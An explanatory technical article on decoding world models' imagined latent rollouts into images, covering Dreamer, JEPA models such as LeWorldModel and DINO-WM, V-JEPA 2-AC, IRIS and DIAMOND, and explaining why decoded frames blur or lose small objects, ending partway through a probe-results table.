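# Decoding a world model's imagined futures into images, and what the images can and cannot show

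## World models and their imagined futures

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions of an agent in it, such as a robot arm or a video game character. A system with a world model can compare the predicted results of different courses of action before choosing one. Many world models make these predictions as vectors, lists of numbers that summarise a scene but that people cannot read. Researchers therefore often add a decoder, a network that turns each vector into an image, so that people can view the predicted future as a strip of frames or a short film. Errors in these images can come from either the world model or the decoder.

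People use the term "world model" loosely. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) lists compact predictors for planning, video generators, learned simulators and reasoning modules inside robot policies as things that go by the name. The survey itself defines a world model by its function, as a system that estimates how the outside world evolves and, in robotics, how it evolves under the robot's own intervention. This excludes networks that only recognise objects or only score how good a situation is. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang et al., 2025) reserves the name for a pair of networks, the encoder and the predictor.

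### From an image to an imagined rollout

The notation below follows *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which presents a small model that several later papers from 2026 build on or compare against.

- Observation, oₜ: the image that a camera or simulator delivers at time t.
- Encoder, zₜ = enc(oₜ): the network that turns an observed image into a latent state.
- Latent state, zₜ: the vector, or grid of vectors, in which the model stores its summary of the situation.
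- Predictor, ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ): the network that turns a latent state and an action aₜ into the next latent state. The hat marks a prediction, and many papers call this network the dynamics model.
- Imagined rollout, ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(ẑₜ, aₜ), starting from ẑ₁ = enc(o₁): a chain of predicted latent states, each computed from the one before, with no new observations.

The lines for the predictor and the rollout differ by a single hat, which marks that in a rollout the predictor's input is its own earlier output. Only the starting state comes from a real image, so nothing corrects mistakes along the way, and errors tend to grow as the rollout gets longer.

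In LeWorldModel, an observation is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, which the encoder reduces to a single vector of 192. Other models store more, including DINO-WM, an earlier model that uses a large ready-made vision network as its encoder. It keeps a grid of roughly 200 vectors, one for each patch of the image. Each predictor step in LeWorldModel covers a block of five actions, so a rollout of five steps looks 25 actions ahead.

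A decoder adds one further operation, dec(ẑₜ), and its output is an imagined frame. The rollout itself never needs it.

### Why people want to look inside

To plan with LeWorldModel, the user supplies a picture of the goal. The encoder turns that picture into a latent state z_g, and the cost of a plan is the squared distance between z_g and the last state of the rollout:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where H is the number of steps. A search procedure called the cross-entropy method then draws 300 random action sequences, rolls each one out, keeps the 30 cheapest and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those. On one of the test tasks it repeats this up to 30 times. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the resulting count for DINO-WM, which uses the same settings: 9,000 rollouts for each round of planning. At five steps per rollout that makes 45,000 predictor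 steps.

The planner outputs a list of actions and a number. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026), which presents a faster planner trained on top of LeWorldModel, describes its objective as a distance "between vectors no one can look at". If the agent fails, an engineer cannot tell from the distance alone whether the rollout put an object in the wrong place or lost it altogether, or whether the rollout was right and the distance was a poor guide to success. Bansal and colleagues trained decoders for this reason, and kept them out of the control loop.

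Some systems learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) inside the world model instead of searching at every decision, and their computations are just as hard to read. The best-known are the Dreamer agents, which train their policies on imagined rollouts. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the second Dreamer, reports that 2,500 latent trajectories can run in parallel on a single graphics processor because the system does not predict images while it learns behaviour. Omitting the images speeds up learning but also makes the computations hard to read. Wang and colleagues see this as a drawback for robots, since a compact latent model can support efficient control while hiding the physical structure that an inspector would want to check.

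### Three families of world model

World models differ in what they are trained to predict, and this determines whether a model comes with a decoder or someone has to add one.

Models in the Dreamer line learn by reconstructing images. The line begins with PlaNet, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, trained to make the following quantity as large as possible, summed over time and averaged over sampled latent states:

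ln p(oₜ | zₜ) − KL[ q(zₜ | images and actions so far) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ]

The term on the left is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from the latent state. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, here the distribution over latent states inferred with the new image and the one predicted without it. So the latent state has to be predictable and contain enough information to reconstruct the scene. PlaNet needs the decoder only during training, because its planner scores thousands of action sequences without decoding any of them into images.

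In principle, a model could learn what to represent from rewards alone. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) argued in *Dream to Control*, the first Dreamer paper, that when data is limited and rewards are rare, learning about the images as well is likely to help. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the third Dreamer paper, supports this with an experiment that blocked either the reward signal or the reconstruction signal from shaping the latent states. The agent relied mostly on the reconstruction signal.

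A different family never trains against pixels. Its largest branch at present is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, to which LeWorldModel and DINO-WM belong. The predictor's target is the latent state that the encoder computes from the next real image, and the loss for LeWorldModel is

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

With the left-hand term alone, the encoder could map every image to the same vector and score perfectly. Researchers call this failure collapse. SIGReg prevents it by pushing the latent states Z towards a spread-out Gaussian distribution, and λ sets the strength of the push. DINO-WM instead avoids collapse by keeping its encoder frozen.

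MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, also does not use reconstruction. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) says that MuZero learns a model that predicts only the quantities relevant to planning. Terver and colleagues distinguish MuZero from their JEPA models, which do not predict rewards or values, but neither kind of model has to retain the information needed to produce an image. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) notes that JEPA models have no generative component, so producing images requires training a decoder on the learned latent states.

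The remaining family, which includes DeepMind's Genie and NVIDIA's Cosmos, outputs video, so each prediction is visible as soon as the model makes it. Zidan and colleagues record an argument, started by OpenAI's Sora, over whether a video generator is a world model at all. Wang and colleagues note as a drawback that a model working in pixels may use its capacity on texture and lighting, and they warn that a convincing video can still get contact between objects wrong.

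The borders are not sharp. Dreamer 4, described below, draws on both the reconstruction family and the video family.

### From dream environments to Dreamer 4

In 1990, Schmidhuber described recurrent networks that predict an agent's future inputs. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) made "world model" a common term in deep learning with *World Models*, in which they trained an agent inside what they called a dream. The agent had to survive monsters throwing fireballs across a room in a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooter game *Doom*. They used 10,000 episodes of random play to train an encoder that reduced each frame to 64 numbers, and a recurrent network that predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A controller with only 1,088 parameters then learned to dodge fireballs entirely within those predictions.

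Moved to the real game, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average over 100 trials, well above the 750 that counts as a solution, though with a very wide spread. It had never used a decoded image in training; the decoder rendered the dream for human viewers. Those renderings did not even get the number of monsters right. Ha and Schmidhuber observed that the policy worked anyway, which is an early hint that how good the picture looks and how useful the latent state is are separate matters. (In early runs the controller also found ways to exploit the model's mistakes.)

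PlaNet and the first Dreamer established the format most papers still use to show imagined futures, a strip of small frames running left to right. In PlaNet's strips, which use images of only 64 by 64 pixels, the model receives five real frames, which the decoder reconstructs, and the frames after that, up to 50 steps, are predictions. For the Dreamer strips, Hafner and colleagues took two sequences that the model had not trained on, gave it the first five images of each, and had it predict 45 further steps from the actions alone. They judged the long-range predictions accurate. Two sequences illustrate the model's accuracy more than they measure it. The agent's results were stronger evidence, with an average score of 823 across 20 control tasks, against 332 for PlaNet.

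Minecraft then became the main demonstration. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reported the first agent to collect diamonds in the game from scratch, without human data, by playing for up to 100 million steps. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Dreamer 4 learned without playing the game, using 2,541 hours of recorded human play and practising entirely in imagined rollouts. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and reached a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is low, but the task takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done it from recordings alone.

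In training, a tokenizer, which combines an encoder and a decoder, first learns to compress video frames and rebuild them, including frames with missing patches. The researchers then freeze it and train a large predictor on the compressed frames and the actions. Finally, the policy learns from rollouts of compressed frames, while another part of the network estimates the reward at each step. Policy learning does not need pixels, and the imagined training sequences in the paper's opening figure are decoded "for visualization". They show blocks breaking, tools in use and crafting tables opening.

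The Dreamer 4 paper also reports a more demanding test of the images than looking at them. A human player used a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks inside the decoded world, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, and none in the smaller version. Since the player could steer only by what was on the screen, the frames must have followed the actions fairly closely, although items in the inventory sometimes blurred or changed.

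Papers on JEPA models still use the image strip. *LeWAM* (October 2026) shows recorded frames beside images decoded from the model's encodings and predictions, using a decoder trained after the world model was finished.

### TwoRooms and Push-T

Much of the recent work on decoding uses two toy environments. Both are flat and simulated, and a few numbers describe everything that can change in them, so researchers can check a decoded image, or the latent state behind it, against the true state.

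In TwoRooms (also written TwoRoom or Two-Room), the agent is a red dot that must travel from a random point in one room to a target in the other, through a single door in the wall between them. The usual training set holds 10,000 episodes, generated by a simple rule that heads for the door and then for the target, with some noise. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, an episode succeeds if the dot ends within 16 pixels of its target. Two coordinates fully describe the dot's state, but predicting its movement is not trivial because a small difference in position decides whether it passes through the door or stops at the wall.

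In Push-T, a blue dot called the pusher must move a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. It can only push the block, so it often has to travel around it first. The released data contain 18,685 expert episodes, about 2.3 million frames. Success requires a position error below 20 pixels and an angle error below π/9 (20 degrees). A decoded frame therefore has to show the block's angle correctly, as well as the positions of the block and the pusher. The angle is harder to recover from LeWorldModel's latent states: in tests by Maes and colleagues, small networks trained to read those states predicted the block's position more accurately.

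### Measuring the difference between two images

To compare a decoded image with a real one, papers mostly start from the mean squared error (MSE). Write x₁ to xₙ for the pixel values of the real image and y₁ to yₙ for those of the decoded one, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue. Then

MSE = (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

With pixel values between 0 and 1, identical images have an MSE of 0, and a black image against a white one has an MSE of 1. Useful values are tiny, so many papers convert them to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

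PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

The 1 in the fraction is the square of the largest possible pixel value. Higher scores are better. Each tenfold drop in the error adds 10 decibels, and halving the error adds about 3.

Neither number means much without a baseline. Bansal and colleagues compared their decoders with a baseline that always outputs the dataset's average image. In TwoRooms, the average image cannot show where the agent is, but its MSE is only 0.00193 (27 decibels) because the agent is a dot that covers very few pixels. The decoder's MSE was 324 times smaller (about 52 decibels). On fresh Push-T frames, the decoder's lead was much narrower, with an MSE of 0.00128 (29 decibels) against 0.00473 (23 decibels) for the average image.

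PSNR also depends on how it is averaged. For TwoRooms, Bansal and colleagues report a PSNR of 54.8 decibels, which is higher than their mean error implies. They may have computed the PSNR of each frame and then averaged the results, which never gives a lower figure than converting the mean error and usually gives a higher one.

The same papers use mean squared error between latent states to measure how far a rollout has drifted from the encoding of what really happened. These errors have no fixed scale, so a latent error of 0.1 in one model cannot be compared with 0.1 in another, or with an error in pixels.

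## How a predicted state becomes a picture

With JEPA models, researchers usually train the decoder after the world model is finished, whereas the Dreamer agents learn theirs together with the rest of the model. Video generators output images directly. The imagined frames look much the same in all of these cases, but what a viewer can conclude from them depends on how they were produced.

### Adding a decoder to a finished model

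A post-hoc decoder requires no labels and no change to the world model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and the predictor, so that training the decoder cannot alter them.
2. Run recorded images through the encoder and keep each latent state together with its image. Every recorded frame gives one pair (zₜ, oₜ).
3. Train the decoder, written D from here on, to rebuild the image from the latent state, usually by minimising the squared error ‖D(zₜ) − oₜ‖².
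4. Roll the predictor forward from a starting image and a list of actions, and apply D to each predicted state ẑₜ to get the imagined frames.

The decoder's training pairs from step 2 all come from real images. In step 4 it decodes predicted states, which it was not trained on and which may differ from anything the encoder would produce, so imagined frames can be worse than reconstructions.

The decoder for LeWorldModel expands a latent state of 192 numbers into an image of 150,528 colour values. Maes and colleagues divide the image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and give each square its own learned vector. Over several layers, the decoder combines each vector with the latent state, and a final linear step converts the result into the square's 768 colour values. Only the latent state differs from one frame to the next, so parts of the image that never change, such as a fixed background,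 can come from weights the decoder learned over the whole dataset.

Maes and colleagues also decoded images at successive stages of LeWorldModel's training, and the later images show more of the scene. They take this as a sign that the latent states are gaining information, but the decoder may also have been improving. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* shows a similar series for LeWorldModel in which the images become steadily more accurate even though the latent states are frozen and only the decoder is being trained.

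*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which adds a long-range planner to several existing world models, uses decoders to display the planner's intermediate goals. The images are not used in planning or training. For a maze task, the researchers used a probe instead of an image decoder. The probe is a small network that reads the agent's two coordinates from the latent state, and the researchers plotted the predicted path on a picture of the real maze. Only the path comes from the world model, so the picture cannot show whether the latent states represent the walls correctly.

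### Training the decoder together with the world model

In the Dreamer agents, the reconstruction error trains the encoder as well as the decoder, so it helps to determine what the latent state contains. The third Dreamer minimises the following loss, summed over the time steps of a recorded sequence:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | sₜ) − ln p(cₜ | sₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])

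L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

Here sₜ is the full latent state, made up of a recurrent memory and a sampled part. The reward is rₜ, and cₜ records whether the episode continues. As in PlaNet's objective, q is the distribution inferred with the new image and p the one predicted without it. In each term, sg ("stop-gradient") marks the side that the term leaves unchanged. L_dyn therefore moves the prediction towards the inferred state, while L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, makes the inferred state easier to predict. Both terms have no effect once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), which guards against latent states that are easy to predict because they contain almost no information.

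The image term, −ln p(oₜ | sₜ), favours latent states that keep pixel detail. For a Gaussian image model with unit variance, it equals half the squared error between the real image and the decoded one, plus a constant. Suppose a shadow darkens half of a 64-by-64 grey image by 0.1 in every other frame. If the encoder leaves the shadow out, the decoder must output the same image with and without it. Its best output is a shade halfway between, which is wrong by 0.05 on 2,048 pixels and gives a squared error of about 5 in every frame. If the latent state records the shadow, that error can fall to zero. The size of this reduction depends on how many pixels change and by how much, regardless of whether the shadow matters to the task.

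The KL terms work against this when a detail is hard to predict. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* explains why the balance is hard to set. Complex 3D scenes contain much detail that is unnecessary for control, so they need strong pressure towards predictable states. In games with static backgrounds, a single pixel may matter, so the pressure should be weak. Hafner and colleagues found that the 1-nat threshold and the small weight on L_rep let them use the same settings for both.

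Joint training makes images easier to decode than they are for a post-hoc decoder, because it pushes the information needed for an image into the latent state. It does not guarantee good imagined frames, though, because the image term applies to latent states inferred with the help of the real image, while the states in a rollout come from the prediction p alone.

### When the image itself is the prediction

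If a video model's output shows an object in the wrong place, the model predicted the wrong place. With a decoded latent state, the same picture could also result from a correct prediction and a poor decoder.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared its latent world model with AVDC, a diffusion model that generates a video from a starting image and a written goal. (Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps.) AVDC's frames looked realistic, but objects sometimes changed drastically within a single timestep. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version that generates the next image from the current image and an action. Over long rollouts, its predictions drifted too far from the real outcome for accurate planning. The comparison shows that a sharp image can still be a bad prediction, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of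 current video models because AVDC dates from 2023.

Many video generators predict compressed frames, then use a decoder to convert them to pixels. Dreamer 4 works this way. Its compressed frames retain most of the information needed to produce the picture, but the decoder may still add fine texture.

### Why squared error produces an average image

Several different images can share one latent state, or have states so similar that the decoder cannot separate them. A short calculation shows exactly how this affects a decoder trained on squared error.

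Take one latent state z, and let o be an image drawn at random from the training images compatible with it. Write m = E[o | z] for the average of those images, pixel by pixel. If the decoder outputs some image y for this state, its expected squared error is

E[‖y − o‖² | z] = ‖y − m‖² + E[‖m − o‖² | z]

To get this, write y − o as (y − m) + (m − o) and multiply out the square. The cross term is 2(y − m) · E[m − o | z], which is zero because m is the average of o. The last term in the equation does not depend on y, so the error is smallest when y equals m. Hence

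D(z) = E[o | z]

The decoder that minimizes squared error outputs the average of all images compatible with the latent state, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data.

Suppose the scene is a one-pixel black dot on a white background, and the latent state is compatible with two positions that occur equally often. The average image has two grey dots. Each is wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A decoder that draws one black dot has no error half the time and a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 the other half, which averages to 1. The image with two grey dots has half the error, although no real frame looks like it.

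If the latent state completely identifies the image, the decoder averages over only that image and its output is sharp. If the state contains no information about the image, the decoder outputs the average of the whole dataset, which Bansal and colleagues used as the baseline for their decoders.

A blurred region in a decoded image is therefore a sign that compatible images differ there, not that the world model predicts something hazy. A grey smear where an object should be may mean that the latent state contains only the object's rough position. In a scene as simple as the dot's, the shade can be read as a probability. If the dot is on the left in 80% of the compatible training images, the left-hand dot comes out 80% black. But that percentage describes the training data and need not match how likely the position is in the current situation.

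Blur can also have other causes. The calculation assumes that the decoder is flexible enough and trained long enough to reach the minimum, but real decoders may fall short. In an imagined frame, the prediction may also be vague. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, for example, the long-range predictor receives a compressed summary of many actions. When the researchers made this summary smaller, the decoded predictions became blurrier, though they often still showed contact between objects and the direction of movement. The encoder was frozen and the decoder was trained only on the encoder's states, so the extra blur came from the predictions.

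A sharp object in a decoded image is also weak evidence that the latent state represents that object. Zhou and colleagues use a version of Push-T in which a green T stays fixed in the scene as a visual reference. The green T is in the same place in every image compatible with the latent state, so the average of those images shows it sharply even if the state contains nothing about it.

The result also depends on the loss. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* describes two image decoders, both 12-block transformers. The one for Push-T minimises squared error, while the one for a real robot arm minimises absolute error, so its best output is each pixel's median across the compatible images. If the dot is in one place in 60% of those images and in another in 40%, the median image shows a sharp black dot in the likelier place only. If three places are equally likely, each pixel is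 white in at least two thirds of the images, so the median image is blank. When the latent state doesn't determine an object's position, a decoder trained with absolute error can therefore show the object in one definite position or leave it out. Generative decoders also avoid the average, by sampling one of the compatible images.

### The decoder for V-JEPA 2-AC

V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model from Meta for controlling robot arms, is a large-scale case of the post-hoc procedure. Its encoder is a vision network with about a billion parameters, pretrained on video. Its predictor learned from less than 62 hours of footage in DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings. To make the predictions visible, the developers trained a decoder on DROID as follows:

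- **Input:** latent states from the frozen encoder, which processes clips of four frames. The decoder handles each frame separately.
- **Network:** a feed-forward vision transformer of the standard size ViT-L, roughly 300 million parameters. It involves no sampling, so it is a deterministic decoder.
- **Output:** a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.
- **Loss:** the mean squared error between the output and the real frame.
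- **Training:** 150,000 steps with 1,024 frames each, or about 154 million frames counting repeats. The learning rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and then declines along a cosine curve.
- **Use:** the developers apply the finished decoder, without further training, to the states that the predictor outputs.

The developers say that they chose a simple feed-forward network, and decoded single frames instead of whole videos, to make the decoder a better "interpretability tool" for analysing rollouts. They do not explain why this helps, but there are two likely reasons. A decoder with access to neighbouring frames could restore an object that one of the predicted states had lost, and a decoder that samples could add a plausible object that none of the states contained. A network that converts one state at a time, always in the same way, is less able to hide a mistake in the rollout.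 The drawback is that its images are averaged and blurry.

The developers show the results in three rows. The top row contains real frames from a robot in their laboratory, the middle row contains reconstructions of those frames, and the bottom row contains imagined frames, which the model computed from the first frame and the robot's actual actions. The reconstructions show the parts of the scene that matter for controlling the arm, but the background is blurry. The developers attribute this partly to the decoder's low capacity. The averaging result offers another possible explanation, that the encoder's states do not specify the background, so the blur alone does not show how much of the background the model represents.

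In the bottom row, the arm moves as it should while the shelf and other untouched objects stay still. By the last frame, the cup is slightly lower than in the real recording. The reconstruction row uses the same decoder, so a displacement that appears only in the bottom row probably comes from the predictor.

The developers also ran identical arm movements through the model with the gripper closed and then open. In the decoded frames, the cup moves with the closed gripper and stays where it is when the gripper is open. They say this suggests "a reasonable understanding of intuitive physics". A few selected rollouts are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the comparison is well designed. The difference between the two runs must come from the predicted states, because a decoder that simply reproduced a common pattern from its training images, such as a cup near a gripper, would not place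 the cup differently in each.

### The decoder for DINO-WM and its effect on planning

DINO-WM's decoder receives a much larger input than LeWorldModel's. DINO-WM's encoder, the pretrained vision network DINOv2, turns an image into a 14 by 14 grid of vectors with 384 numbers each. That makes 75,264 numbers, 392 times as many as in LeWorldModel's single vector. The decoder is a stack of transposed convolutions, layers that enlarge a grid of features step by step to the size of the image. It learns from encoder states with the squared-error loss, separately from the predictor, and Zhou and colleagues describe the decoder as optional.

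Zhou and colleagues scored the imagined frames with LPIPS, which compares two images using the internal features of a neural network and is lower for more similar images. On Push-T, DINO-WM scored 0.007, while a version that used DINOv2's single summary vector instead of the grid scored 0.039. That version's plans succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 90% for DINO-WM. The summary vector loses spatial information, which makes both the images and the plans worse.

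More training data also improved both the decoded images and the planner's success rate. With 200 training episodes, the decoded predictions scored 0.056 and the planner succeeded in 8% of tests. With 18,500 episodes, the figures were 0.005 and 92%. The planner does not use the decoder, so its higher success rate must come from better predictions. Better predictions probably also account for much of the improvement in the images.

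Zhou and colleagues then used the decoder's loss to train the predictor as well, so that predicted states had to produce good images as well as match the encoder's states. Success on Push-T fell from 92% to 80%. The main Push-T results come from 50 test episodes. If this comparison used the same number, the difference is 46 successes against 40, which could be chance. Maes and colleagues later found a similar drop in LeWorldModel, from 96% to 86% on Push-T, when they added a reconstruction loss. The results also varied more with the added loss.

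| Model | Success on Push-T without the decoder's loss | With the decoder's loss | What the added loss can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 92% | 80% | The predictor only |
| LeWorldModel | 96% | 86% | The encoder and the predictor |

Maes and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction loss makes the model encode visual details that are irrelevant for control. This is plausible for LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder, and it fits the example of the shadow above. But it cannot explain the drop in DINO-WM, whose frozen encoder stores the same details with or without the loss. In DINO-WM, the added loss can only change which features the predictor predicts most accurately. The predictor probably became more accurate on features that affect many pixels and less accurate on others that matter for the planner's distance measure.

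These results seem to conflict with those for the third Dreamer, which relied mostly on the reconstruction signal, but the two kinds of experiment remove different things. When Hafner and colleagues blocked the reconstruction signal, only rewards and values were left to shape the latent state. Without the decoder's loss, DINO-WM still has features that DINOv2 learned from a huge collection of images, and LeWorldModel is still trained to predict its next latent state without letting all states collapse into one. The third Dreamer may have needed a rich training signal that does not depend on rewards, of which reconstruction is one example.

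Zhou and colleagues also found that reconstruction is not sufficient for good planning. They trained DreamerV3 on the same recordings as DINO-WM, without rewards, and used it for planning. It succeeded in every test on two simple navigation tasks but in only 30% of tests on Push-T. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reconstruction, because only DINO-WM had a pretrained encoder.

Three papers from March 2026 test the idea more directly by replacing reconstruction in Dreamer-style agents with another signal. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) changes only the reconstruction objective of the third Dreamer. Its replacement aligns the latent state with the encoder's summary of the current image and discourages different parts of the state from carrying the same information. The paper reports better efficiency and robustness. The agent in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) matches the version with reconstruction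 on Crafter, a survival game benchmark. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) trains its agent to predict the encoder's summary of the next image. The agent improved on memory and navigation tasks in the 3D environment DeepMind Lab and matched strong competitors on a standard set of control tasks. The paper attributes the gains to predicting the next summary with a network that takes the preceding sequence into account.

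Unlike earlier Dreamers, these agents do not produce images as a by-product of training, so viewing their imagined futures requires training a post-hoc decoder, as with a JEPA model.

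## Low resolution, blur and lost small objects

A ball can be missing from an imagined frame because the frame has too few pixels to show it, because the latent state is too small to record its position, or because the training loss hardly changes when the ball disappears. These causes look the same in the image but need different fixes. For example, increasing the image resolution won't restore a ball that training has left out of the latent state.

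### What a missing ball costs

Take an image of 64 by 64 pixels with a ball of 2 by 2 pixels, and let the ball differ from the background by 1, the largest possible difference. The ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels. If a decoded image is perfect except that the ball has vanished, then

MSE = 4 · 1² / 4,096 ≈ 0.001

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1,024) ≈ 30 dB

This score is slightly better than the 29 decibels of Bansal and colleagues' blurry Push-T decoder. An error of 1/32 in every pixel, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, would give exactly the same score as losing the ball.

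At 224 by 224, the same ball covers 7 by 7 pixels, or 49 of 50,176. Its share of the image is unchanged, so the error and the PSNR are too. More pixels help only with objects that are too small for the coarser grid. An object that fills one pixel of an 84 by 84 frame covers the area of only 0.58 pixels when the frame is shrunk to 64 by 64. If the shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, at most 58% of the object's contrast remains, and the squared error from omitting it falls to about a third.

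PlaNet's training objective also penalises storing the ball. Leaving the ball out of a greyscale image adds half its squared error, which is 2, to the image term. The KL term penalises information that the model could not predict. If the ball could be in any of about 4,000 places, recording which one adds ln 4,000, or about 8.3, so the total loss is lower when the model leaves the ball out. A ball that moves predictably adds far less per frame, and keeping it then lowers the loss. For Atari games, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* multiplies the KL term by 0.1, which favours keeping detail. Even so, the paper suggests that the agent struggled with Video Pinball because the ball is a single pixel.

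Other researchers had already run into this problem. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them) mostly failed to reproduce the ball in Pong. A trained agent scored much lower when it played from these rebuilt frames than when it played from frames produced by a model whose loss gave extra weight to the pixels that affected the agent's decisions. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021), an Atari model trained on reconstruction left out the foreground completely.

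Researchers still use loss weighting as a remedy. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) covers up parts of the image, measures how the controller responds, and gives more weight to the pixels that affect the response. By design, the method is less accurate in the rest of the image. It also needs a finished controller, which a general-purpose world model may not have.

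### Frame sizes since 2018

For years, several well-known agents that learn from imagined rollouts used images of 64 by 64 pixels. The second Dreamer reused the first Dreamer's network, so it shrank Atari frames from 84 by 84 to 64 by 64. Two later Atari agents also used 64 by 64 images, IRIS (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022, *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*) and DIAMOND (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024, *Diffusion for World Modeling*).

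| Model | Year | Frame size in pixels | Pixels per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet and the first Dreamer | 2018–2019 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Second Dreamer | 2020 | 64 × 64, shrunk from 84 × 84 | 4,096 |
| IRIS | 2022 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| DIAMOND on Atari | 2024 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| DIAMOND on *Counter-Strike* | 2024 | 56 × 30, enlarged to 280 × 150 | 1,680 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 2025 | 256 × 256 | 65,536 |
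| Dreamer 4 | 2025 | 640 × 360 | 230,400 |
| LeWorldModel | 2026 | 224 × 224 | 50,176 |

The image on screen can have more pixels than the world model predicted. For the shooter game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, Alonso and colleagues reduced the recorded frames to 56 by 30 pixels to save computation, and trained a second diffusion model to enlarge the predictions. The viewer sees 25 pixels for every one the world model predicted.

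### IRIS and DIAMOND

IRIS turns each frame into a short list of tokens from a learned vocabulary of 512. A transformer predicts the next frame's tokens, and a decoder turns them into an image. The policy receives decoded images both in imagined rollouts and in the real game, so the agent cannot see anything missing from them. The Dreamer agents' policies, by contrast, never use the decoder's output.

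By default, each frame gets 16 tokens of at most 9 bits each, or 144 bits in total. Micheli and colleagues found that this was too little for the game *Alien*, where the decoder often erased the player, switched colours and misplaced rewards. With 64 tokens, or 576 bits, the decoder reconstructed the player, enemies and rewards correctly. The frames were 64 by 64 pixels in both cases, so the limit was the capacity of the latent state, not the number of pixels.

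The agent's scores rose in all three games that they retested, though by very different amounts:

| Game | Score with 16 tokens | Score with 64 tokens | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 420 | 570 | 7,128 |
| *Asterix* | 854 | 1,890 | 8,503 |
| *Bank Heist* | 53 | 283 | 753 |

The gain was modest in *Alien*, the game where the repair was visible. Micheli and colleagues conclude that the game is also hard to learn for reasons unrelated to the image.

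DIAMOND predicts pixels directly with a diffusion model, without using tokens. Alonso and colleagues trained it and IRIS on the same 100,000 recorded frames per game and compared the frames they imagined. In IRIS's version of *Asterix*, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and then into a reward again within four frames. IRIS also changed bricks and scores without cause in *Breakout*, and in *Road Runner* it made the small blue dots that the player collects appear and disappear. DIAMOND's frames had none of these errors. A mistake of a few pixels can be serious in these games because an agent should approach rewards and avoid enemies.

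The scores mostly fit this account. After two hours of play per game, DIAMOND outscored IRIS by 3,699 to 854 in *Asterix*, 133 to 84 in *Breakout*, and 20,673 to 9,615 in *Road Runner*. Over 26 games, DIAMOND averaged 1.46 times the human level and IRIS averaged 1.05. Alonso and colleagues credit the world model for the improvement, because the two agents learn in similar ways. But DIAMOND did worse than IRIS in some games, scoring 288 to IRIS's 2,034 in *Demon Attack* and 20 to its 53 in *Bank Heist*, where the extra tokens had helped IRIS a lot. Accurate small details evidently help in some games, but they do not determine the score alone.

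One of DIAMOND's images also shows how to tell averaging from low resolution. In *Boxing*, the agent controls the white player, and the black player's moves are unpredictable. When the diffusion model generated each frame in a single step, its output was close to the average of the possible images, so the black player was blurry while the white player was sharp. Low resolution would have affected both players. With more steps, the model generated just one of the possible positions, and both players were sharp.

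### Details lost from a large latent state

LeWorldModel's decoder produces 784 colour values for every number in the latent state. This ratio is weak evidence that missing detail comes from too small a latent state, because five numbers can describe everything that changes in Push-T: two for the pusher's position, two for the block's, and one for the block's angle. Size does matter to some extent. Maes and colleagues found that planning got worse when the latent state had fewer than about 184 numbers. But more recent experiments have found objects missing from latent states that were more than large enough to hold them.

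In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) built a version of Pong with six true state values and trained LeWorldModel on it with the usual 192 latent numbers. They trained probes to read the ball, the bats and the score from the latent state. On their error scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
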